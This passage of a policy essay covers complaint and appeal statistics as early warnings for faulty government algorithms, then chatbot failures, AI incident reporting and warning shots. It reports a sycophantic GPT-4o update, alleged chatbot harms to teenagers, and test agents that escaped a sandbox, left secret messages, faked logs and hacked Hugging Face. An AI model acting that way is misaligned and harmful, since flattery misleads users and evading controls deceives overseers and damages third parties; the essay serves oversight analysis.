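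Passers-by can film a robotaxi that fails to stop for a row of cones, but the only witness to a false fraud flag is usually the person accused. None of these reporting systems depends on reports from people in that position.

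## Complaints, appeals and public registers as early warnings

A woman wrongly accused of benefit fraud can't tell whether one official made a mistake or a system is making the same mistake about thousands of people. Someone who read all the complaints together might be able to tell. Most complaints offices handle them one at a time, so they can answer each person without fixing the fault.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must reply. The vaccine reporting system VAERS collects reports of illness after vaccination, and its managers look for illnesses that occur more often than expected. Many side effects were first detected this way, whereas Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that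 resulted from patterns in the bank complaints. This may understate the bureau's use of complaints, which it has long said help it choose whom to investigate.

### Finding a group that complains too often

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of pooling into a statistical test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system has dealt with. If single parents are 10% of the people a fraud tool scores but 20% of those who complain about it, they are over-represented by a factor of two.

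The tool may treat single parents worse, or they may complain more readily, so the test needs an assumption about how much reporting habits differ. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its ratio of reports to harm is at most b times the average, then its true risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. With β at 2 and b at 1.25, the single parents' risk would be at least 1.6 times the average. The complaints alone aren't enough to calculate b, so someone has to estimate it from a survey or make a cautious guess. In its simplest form, the test also assumes that reports arrive independently, which is false if a newspaper article prompts one group to complain all at once.

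The researchers first tried the test on myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that Covid-19 vaccines are known to cause in a small number of young men. They replayed the real VAERS reports of it in date order and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, allowing a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. One version of the test, which looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports, flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Published studies later confirmed the pattern. However, the researchers had the advantage of already knowing which illness to look for.

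Their second example, mortgage lending, was harder. No complaints existed, so they simulated them from 2019 US loan decisions. They wanted to find groups whose financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often, but applicants with weak finances could complain too. With β at 1.2, the same version of the test flagged a first group after roughly 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on who complained. That group's true risk was 65% to 70% above average. With β at 1.8, the test needed 4,600 to 16,400 reports. A quicker version sometimes needed only 271, but the groups it then flagged had a risk just 5% above average.

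A national benefits agency might collect 600 complaints about one tool, but a city probably wouldn't. The test can also miss a fault that affects every group alike. To catch such a fault, someone has to compare the system's behavior with that of a sound one. Appeals suit this comparison because an independent person has already judged whether each complaint was justified.

### An alarm that counts appeals

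Suppose that 20% of appeals succeed when a system is sound and 50% succeed when it is faulty. An official keeps a running total that starts at zero. A successful appeal is 2.5 times as likely under a faulty system, so she adds ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. A failed appeal is less likely under a faulty system, so she adds ln(0.5/0.8), or −0.47. She raises the alarm when the total reaches ln(100), or 4.6, because the results are then 100 times as likely under a faulty system as under a sound one.

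If the system is faulty, the total rises by about 0.22 per appeal on average and reaches 4.6 after about 21 decided appeals. If the system is sound, the total falls by about 0.19 per appeal.

| Appeals decided | Successes that raise the alarm | Successes expected if sound | Successes expected if faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| 30 | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| 40 | 17 | 8 | 20 |

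A sound system has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever setting off this alarm, even if the official checks the total after every appeal. If she instead ran an ordinary significance test after every appeal, she would eventually get a false alarm.

A betting game shows why the guarantee holds. A gambler starts with €1 and stakes all her money on each appeal in turn. A successful appeal multiplies her money by 2.5 and a failed one multiplies it by 0.625. If the system is sound, the game is fair, because 20% × 2.5 + 80% × 0.625 = 1. The running total is the logarithm of her money, and the alarm goes off when she reaches €100. In a fair game, no more than one gambler in 100 can ever get that far. If more could, a plan to quit at €100 would return more than the initial €1 on average, and the game would not be fair. This result is Ville's inequality, which Dai and colleagues use to limit false alarms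 in their own test.

Collecting enough decided appeals to trigger a statistical alarm adds little to the delay. Suppose an agency stops 500 people's benefits a month, 20 of them appeal, and a tribunal takes eight months to decide each appeal. If the system is faulty from the first day, the alarm goes off after about nine months, eight of them spent waiting for the first decisions, and by then the agency has stopped 4,500 people's benefits. A looser alarm, with a false-alarm chance of 1 in 20, would need about 13 appeals and save less than two weeks. Halving the tribunal's decision time would save four months. A tribunal that can't speed up every appeal could pick 30 of the new ones at random and decide them within a fortnight.

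### What the appeals leave out

An agency can make a faulty system look sound by settling the strongest appeals before they are heard. If 20 of 40 appeals would succeed and the agency settles 15 of those 20, the tribunal decides the other 25 and only five succeed. That is a success rate of 20%, the same as a sound system would produce. The count therefore has to treat a settlement in the claimant's favour as a success. It also has to include unpublished rulings, such as those in which an Australian tribunal rejected Robodebt's averaging. But a test case that decides 30 identical appeals should count once.

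A low rate of successful appeals is not reassuring if the appeal only repeats the original check, as it did for South Africa's relief grant. Tracking success rates would also have missed the Dutch rule that made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit, because until 2019 the highest court held that the law required full repayment.

People who appeal are also few and unusual. Rotterdam's fraud model sent about 1,000 people a year for investigation. If 1% of them had lost money and appealed, it would have taken about two years to get 21 decisions. Those who do appeal tend to have better documents, more time or a lawyer. If a legal aid office starts choosing the strongest cases, the success rate may rise even though the system hasn't changed, and any rate that stays above about 34% will eventually set off the alarm. An alarm is therefore a reason to check a random sample of cases, including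 those of people who never complained.

People who don't know an algorithm was involved are unlikely to complain about it, and even those who do know can't say what it got wrong unless they know how it works. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes Michigan lawyers who learned about MiDAS, the state's automated fraud-detection system, largely through lawsuits. Ten years after its launch, one of them still wasn't sure he had seen the actual algorithm.

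### Ombudsmen and legal aid groups

Legal aid offices hear from people who never file an appeal, and they notice when many clients bring in the same letter. They can also tell clients when they have a case, which makes appeals a better source of evidence. An ombudsman can ask an agency for its files and examine many complaints in one investigation, as the Dutch ombudsman did for 232 families in 2017. But the Dutch ombudsman could only recommend compensation, and Australia's ombudsman relied on officials who misled him about Robodebt.

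Dai and colleagues compare reporting projects run by a system's owner with those run by outsiders. An owner knows when the software changed and can repair it, but can also ignore the reports or keep them quiet. Outsiders can bring a lawsuit or press attention, but they know less about the system and often run out of money. FairFare, an outside project, pooled ride-hailing drivers' pay records, and its figures helped drivers organise and led to legislation. UberCheats, a browser extension that also checked gig workers' pay, no longer exists.

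An ombudsman would be a sensible body to run the appeals alarm because it has steadier funding than a volunteer project. Each agency could send it a monthly list of appeals lodged, settled and decided. The duty should be narrow. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or vague reporting duties can discourage reporting or give the recipient too much poor data. They recommend compulsory reports for a few clearly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. A benefits agency, for example, could be required to report every decision to stop someone's income that it later reversed.

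### Public registers and impact assessments

Registers are meant to let people see which algorithms the government uses. The Dutch Algorithm Register held 1,424 entries in spring 2026. An entry has fields for the tool's purpose, data, legal basis and human oversight, and for any impact assessment, a study of whom the tool might harm and how its owner will prevent that harm. Dutch ministries have committed to registering high-risk AI and other algorithms that strongly affect people.

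Since 2024, Britain has required central government departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had appeared by that January.

Canada requires more under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire before they launch a tool that helps decide people's cases, and they must publish the result. Tools that score high face stricter requirements, such as outside review and a final decision by a human. Departments must also monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge them. By April 2024 the government had published 18 of these assessments, while the researcher Joanna Redden had counted about 300 automated tools in federal use. Many of those tools don't decide anyone's case and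 so need no assessment, but exemptions alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. In November 2025 Canada added a general register of about 400 AI systems.

Many of the Dutch entries lack detail. The central government's audit service checked 37 of them from ten public bodies, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises the results. The impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not understand a third of them. Under "considerations", owners listed almost only advantages. Five of the ten bodies had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, which is worrying because purchased software was behind the failures in Rotterdam and Michigan.

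The auditors also looked at how eight public bodies managed their algorithms. Only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Without such indicators, an owner can complete every field in the register and still not know whether its tool works. The Dutch data protection authority said the country's tax authority had examined only 3 of 100 algorithms by November 2026 (Drimble, *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht*, 2026).

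OxRec, the Dutch reoffending score, shows that openness achieves little if nobody checks. Its swapped formulas went unnoticed for seven years, even though Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that the probation service was transparent about its tools. Researchers had published the formula, every advice report stated the score, and inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mentioned OxRec's estimates.

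The register did not warn the public even after the service knew about the fault. In December 2025, five months after inspectors had warned the service's managers, the Algorithm Register's entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* listed the tool as "in use" and mentioned no fault. After the pause in February 2026, the Salvation Army, one of the three organisations that use OxRec, changed its entry in the register to "in development" and left the start date blank. A defendant who looked up the tool that month would have concluded that nobody had used it yet.

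Such entries would be much more useful if owners also listed the date and result of the last accuracy check, the known faults, and the number of decisions reversed on appeal. Owners could also publish the software's scores for twenty invented people, which outsiders could check against the formula. Owners may resist. According to Feathers, some US agencies released contracts that called for tests of a fraud tool but withheld the results as confidential.

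### What a false alarm costs

If every tool in the Dutch register were sound and each had its own appeals alarm, up to 14 of the alarms could go off by chance. Raising the threshold to ln(10,000) would make even one false alarm unlikely, but it would increase the number of appeals needed from about 21 to about 41.

Whether pausing a tool is worthwhile depends partly on how many mistakes people make when they take over its decisions. Amsterdam's tests, for example, showed that its caseworkers were biased too. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a month. Staff working alone get 120 wrong, a sound tool gets 80 wrong, and a faulty one gets 250 wrong. Pausing a sound tool for a month causes 40 extra errors, while pausing a faulty one prevents 130. If all errors are equally harmful, a pause is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 40/170, or about 24%.

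The alarm easily meets that standard. If one tool in 20 is faulty, evidence that is 100 times more likely when a tool is faulty than when it isn't raises the probability of a fault to about 84%. By this calculation, the threshold of 4.6 is higher than necessary, since a total of 1.8 would justify a short pause. But this conclusion changes if staff are much worse than the tool or can't handle the work. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid advised suspending OxRec if the service couldn't repair it soon, but acknowledged that it had not studied how a suspension would affect the service's work.

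Owners can often avoid this choice by suspending the consequences instead of the tool. A benefits agency can let its software keep flagging people but continue paying them until someone checks each case. If the alarm was false, the agency has used some staff time and paid some people who weren't entitled to the money. This doesn't work for a reoffending score, because a judge still has to decide about the defendant that day.

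### Who should be able to pause a system

An owner should always be free to stop its own tool, but others should have that power too. Sweden's benefits agency disputed its inspectorate's criticism and kept its profiling system for another seven years. Courts are independent, but a case usually takes years. The best candidate to share the power is a regulator or inspectorate that can examine the software and case files and order a temporary stop. Britain's medicines regulator had that power over the QRISK2 heart-risk calculator, and TPP switched the calculator off within weeks.

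The evidence required should grow with the disruption.

| Evidence | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The appeals alarm goes off | Suspend harmful consequences where possible, while outside reviewers check a random sample of cases | Nobody, because a rule fixed in advance requires it |
| The sample shows more errors than staff make, or the software doesn't match its approved formula in ways that change decisions | Pause the tool until the owner repairs it | The regulator |
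| The owner disputes the pause | Review the evidence within weeks | A court |

A regulator that can pause a tool might do so too readily, because newspapers can name the victim of a tool it left running but not the people caseworkers misjudged during a needless pause. Each pause should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps two months, unless the regulator publishes evidence for extending it. The regulator also needs to know how often staff make mistakes without the tool. Amsterdam measured this before its pilot, but few other agencies have, and the figure is much harder to obtain once staff have spent years seeing the tool's score before deciding.

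## Chatbots and more capable AI: what could replace learning from catastrophe

A chatbot company can replace its product for every user overnight, and users can see when it starts behaving oddly. Faults in chatbots should therefore be easier to correct than faults in fraud scores. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, corrected one within days in 2025. It took longer to correct a fault that showed mainly in long private conversations. In 2026, its AI agents broke into another company's servers during an internal test.

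### The flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

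OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

| Answer | Main score | User rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
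|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With the heavier weight on ratings, training favours the praise, although nobody chose to reward flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. No launch test measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial would not have helped, because it would still have measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery.

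The testers had raised doubts before launch, so the time from warning to correction was a little longer than the four days users were exposed to the new version, but still very short. Users had mocked it online over the weekend, and OpenAI says it was watching user feedback as well as internal signals, so publicity may have hastened the decision. The correction was also easy because the previous version was ready to use.

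The software developer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first statement thin, but he compared the fuller account to a good report on a system outage (Willison, 2025). OpenAI promised in that account to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. But users can also press a company to restore a model it has replaced. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model that August, so many people complained that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

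### Teenagers and chatbots

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to them. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025. Both families sued.

| | Character.AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 28 February 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
| Lawsuit | 22 October 2024 | 26 August 2025 |
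| First product change after the lawsuit | October 2024: messages pointing users to a suicide helpline | 29 September 2025: parental controls |
| Later change | 25 November 2025: no open-ended chats for under-18s | January 2026: software that estimates users' ages |
| California law on companion chatbots | Signed 13 October 2025, in force 1 January 2026 | Same law |

Character.AI announced its first changes within a day or so of the lawsuit, almost eight months after Setzer's death. It took another 13 months to end open-ended chats for minors. OpenAI launched its parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued.

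No court has found that the Character.AI chatbot caused Setzer's death. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that it drew him into an emotional and sexual relationship and failed to respond properly when he mentioned suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, without deciding whether they were true. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

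On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows long. A test made up of single questions would not reveal that fault, and most users would not notice it. Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update. When the company withdrew the update, it restored the previous version, which was probably the one he had used.

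The California law requires companies to publish a plan for responding to suicidal users and to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

Both deaths were public tragedies, whatever part the chatbots played, and the changes came soon after the lawsuits. These cases fit the tragedy thesis better than most of the welfare cases do. An earlier death had much less effect. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with another company's chatbot, but Character.AI did not respond by barring minors from open-ended chats.

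OpenAI could have looked for the problem in its own records. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Of 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. A company that can count such conversations can also sample them at random and check how its model replied, without waiting for a family to find the transcript.

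### The argument over warning shots

In debates about AI, a warning shot is a smaller disaster that would prompt action before a larger one. Some researchers expect warning shots to make advanced AI safer, and others think relying on them is reckless.

Disasters have sometimes led quickly to new rules. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments adopted a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) for releasing AI gradually, so that people and institutions can learn from experience while the stakes are lower.

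In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom rejected trial and error for the gravest risks because nobody would survive to learn from the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar argument to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects methods that control weak systems to fail on the first system able to overpower its makers, leaving no chance to try again. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agreed that people must get the first critical attempt right, but argued that they can learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. They therefore disagree largely about whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones.

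Other sceptics doubt that people would respond well. Nate Soares, in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022), pointed out that even a pandemic had not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Buck Shlegeris argued in 2024 that a developer that caught its AI trying to escape might not stop using it, because staff could disagree about what the evidence meant and competitors would still be advancing quickly.

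A simple model shows what matters. Suppose small AI failures happen w times a year, a fraction r of them lead to effective action, and irreversible failures occur at a rate of c a year. If reform takes T years, and the risk stays constant until then, the chance that reform arrives before an irreversible failure is

rw/(rw + c) × e^(−cT)

The results below are for two small failures a year and c at 0.05, which is roughly a 5% yearly chance of an irreversible failure.

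| Small failures that lead to action | Time reform takes | Chance that reform comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 years | 69% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 year | 76% |
| 5 in 10 | 3 years | 82% |
| 5 in 10 | 1 year | 91% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a society can greatly improve its chances even if it can't control when warnings come. Before the evidence arrives, it can decide what will trigger action and give a regulator the power to act. But if only a tenth of the small failures came to light, because capable systems or companies hid the rest, the 69% would fall to 25%.

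The record of fraud scores, mines and airlines provides evidence about r and T. Airlines appear to learn from incidents in which nobody died, so a warning can be useful without deaths. But near misses that look harmless tend to reassure people, and in coal mines the benefit of a fatal accident disappeared within about five years. The record provides little evidence about c, because the owners could switch the faulty system off, people survived to hold the inquiry, and none of the fraud scores or risk formulas tried to conceal what it was doing.

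### The attack on Hugging Face

A possible warning shot came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and had sealed the agents off from the internet. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

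An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research found that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents.

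This happened during OpenAI's testing, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so it was not a deployment failure in the usual sense. But the test harmed a company that had no part in it, and stronger agents with a worse goal could have done far more damage.

Politicians reacted quickly. On 4 September state legislators from California, New York and Illinois called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). That month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws setting up a system of independent AI auditors. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of a safety bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a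 "kill switch".

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) set out proposals for wider incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to act on them in January 2027, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

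All this happened within four months and without a death, which counts against the view that only tragedy moves politicians. But the new shutdown and reporting rules are still proposals. OpenAI's response was modest, much as Shlegeris had feared. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security. By November the public was using a later version of Astra.

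### What companies must report

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that governments may lock in useless rules if they act early and may act too late if they wait. Incident laws are meant to ease this problem, since incident reports could give governments evidence sooner.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

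- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's internal parameters, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

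Only the last category could cover an event like the attack on Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt. On 10 August a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The report on the faked logs, which came out later that month, makes it much easier to argue that there was deception, though the higher risk of catastrophe would still be in dispute. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that the law requires a company to settle such questions before it reports, even though reports are meant to help settle them.

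State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local he believes the vetoed bill would have covered the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which revealed its role voluntarily, now wants a stronger law.

New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, both due to take effect in 2027, define critical incidents in the same way, so they have the same gap. New York shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The new office that will receive the reports made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight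 office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act has two sets of reporting rules. The first has applied since August 2025 to the most powerful general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The second set covers high-risk uses such as deciding on welfare benefits, but the EU has postponed its rules for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

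| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | One of the four critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another safety agency if urgent | An anonymised yearly summary, from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Individual reports are exempt from public-records law |
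| EU rules for powerful general-purpose models, with the code of practice | Serious harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Reports are confidential |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Death or serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | National regulators | Reports are generally confidential |

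The EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. This requirement fits the Hugging Face attack better than anything in the California law, although it is unclear how far the code applies to models that a company is only testing.

California has not yet published how many reports it has received, and the EU does not appear to have either. California's first yearly summary will cover incidents reviewed since the law took effect. If there are only two or three, anonymity may remove most of what other companies could learn. If there are none, it would be hard to tell whether companies had no incidents or decided that theirs fell below the threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

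The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Mission Local notes, so the federal government relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord has led to deadlines for outside audits, but a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a reporting system usually aims either to help people learn from mistakes or to hold someone responsible, and rarely does both well. Regulators usually receive compulsory reports, while bodies that cannot punish anyone, such as NASA in aviation, tend to run voluntary programmes because people trust them more.

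California's system serves both aims at once. Companies must report to an emergency agency, which can pass the reports to other parts of the state government, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That suits serious harm, which companies should have to report, but it gives an engineer at an AI company little reason to describe an embarrassing near miss that the law does not cover. A separate body could collect reports of near misses, remove the names and warn other developers. After OpenAI's test, it could have told every company running similar tests how the agents had got out.

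Regulators may also not want to hear bad news, because a flood of reports can make them look ineffective. Wei and Heim suggest that independent bodies are better protected from that pressure.

Different people also see different faults. The Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Wei and Heim report that in a study of aircraft striking birds and other animals, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Pesticide reporting is a closer parallel to chatbots, since farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison centres may each see part of the harm. For chatbots, the equivalent reporters would include parents, teachers, doctors and coroners. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical incidents, but a worried parent is unlikely to have witnessed one. Not all AI developers have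 a form for reporting harm, and the existing forms don't always include a question about what happened.

Publishing reports of AI failures carries a risk that aviation reports mostly don't. A report about a confusing runway sign helps every pilot, but a report that explains how an AI model broke into a server may also help a hacker. Wei and Heim therefore distinguish safety information, which people need to share, from security information, which can be dangerous to publish. The organization that receives the reports could send technical details to affected companies first and publish them after the flaw is fixed.

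### Checks before release

A company can also give a new model to a few users before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model's hacking ability had improved sharply, and it wanted them to find and repair flaws in their own software. They had about two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

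Staged access works best when the company already knows what the danger is, and it is less likely to catch rare faults. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 100,000, and the company tests it with 10,000 people who each have one conversation a day. After a week they have had 70,000 conversations, and the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 50%. If 500 million people then have one conversation a week, there will be about 5,000 dangerous answers a week. Testers can improve the odds of catching such faults by recruiting people who resemble those most likely to be harmed and by deliberately running long conversations.

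Staged access would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before any release. To catch a fault like that, an independent reviewer has to examine what happens inside the company during testing.

METR did something close to that at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that the review influenced the announcement but doesn't prove it.

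After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited what outside investigators could examine. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it handled the incident. The ombudsman who cleared Robodebt had similarly depended on the scheme's owner. A reviewer with a legal right to the records could have asked what OpenAI did after it noticed the irregular activity in May.

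When developers publish their safety promises, outsiders have something to check, even without inside access. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation, which remains unproven, but the group could make it only because the framework was public.

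### Protection for staff

Employees may notice a fault before any reviewer does, but they can lose a lot by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. It dropped the practice within about a week of press reports, another case in which publicity led to a correction without a tragedy.

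SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities, and it requires an anonymous internal channel for concerns. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed these protections. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and notices that an agent's logs don't match its network traffic may not qualify, and contractors don't qualify. Older employment laws may protect some of these people, but only if they report something illegal, and much of what worries AI staff is legal.

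### Matching the channel to the fault

| Fault | Most likely to catch it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A change in tone that every user can see | User complaints, with an older version ready to restore | Trials that measure only what users like |
| Bad advice to a few vulnerable people in long conversations | Random samples of conversations, and reports from families and doctors | Tests made up of single questions |
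| A dangerous ability that the company already suspects | Outside tests and staged access | User complaints, which come after release |
| Agents that evade controls during internal testing | Independent access to logs, near-miss reports and protected staff | Laws that require an injury, and staged release |
| A company that breaks its own safety rules | Auditors with a right to the records, and protected staff | Reviews whose scope the company sets |
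| Wrong decisions by a public agency using a general-purpose model | Appeals, and random samples of the agency's cases | Laws aimed at catastrophes |

The fault in the last row could cause the worst harm to a large number of people. Suppose a benefits agency builds a tool on a frontier model, and the tool wrongly accuses 40,000 families of fraud. This would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident under California's definition, because the model would not have helped to build a weapon, escaped control or deceived its developer. The agency holds the case files, so the developer might never learn of the fault. The agency might also blame the developer. The EU's rules for high-risk uses would come closer to covering this case, because they count a breach of fundamental rights as a serious incident, but they will not apply until the end of 2027.
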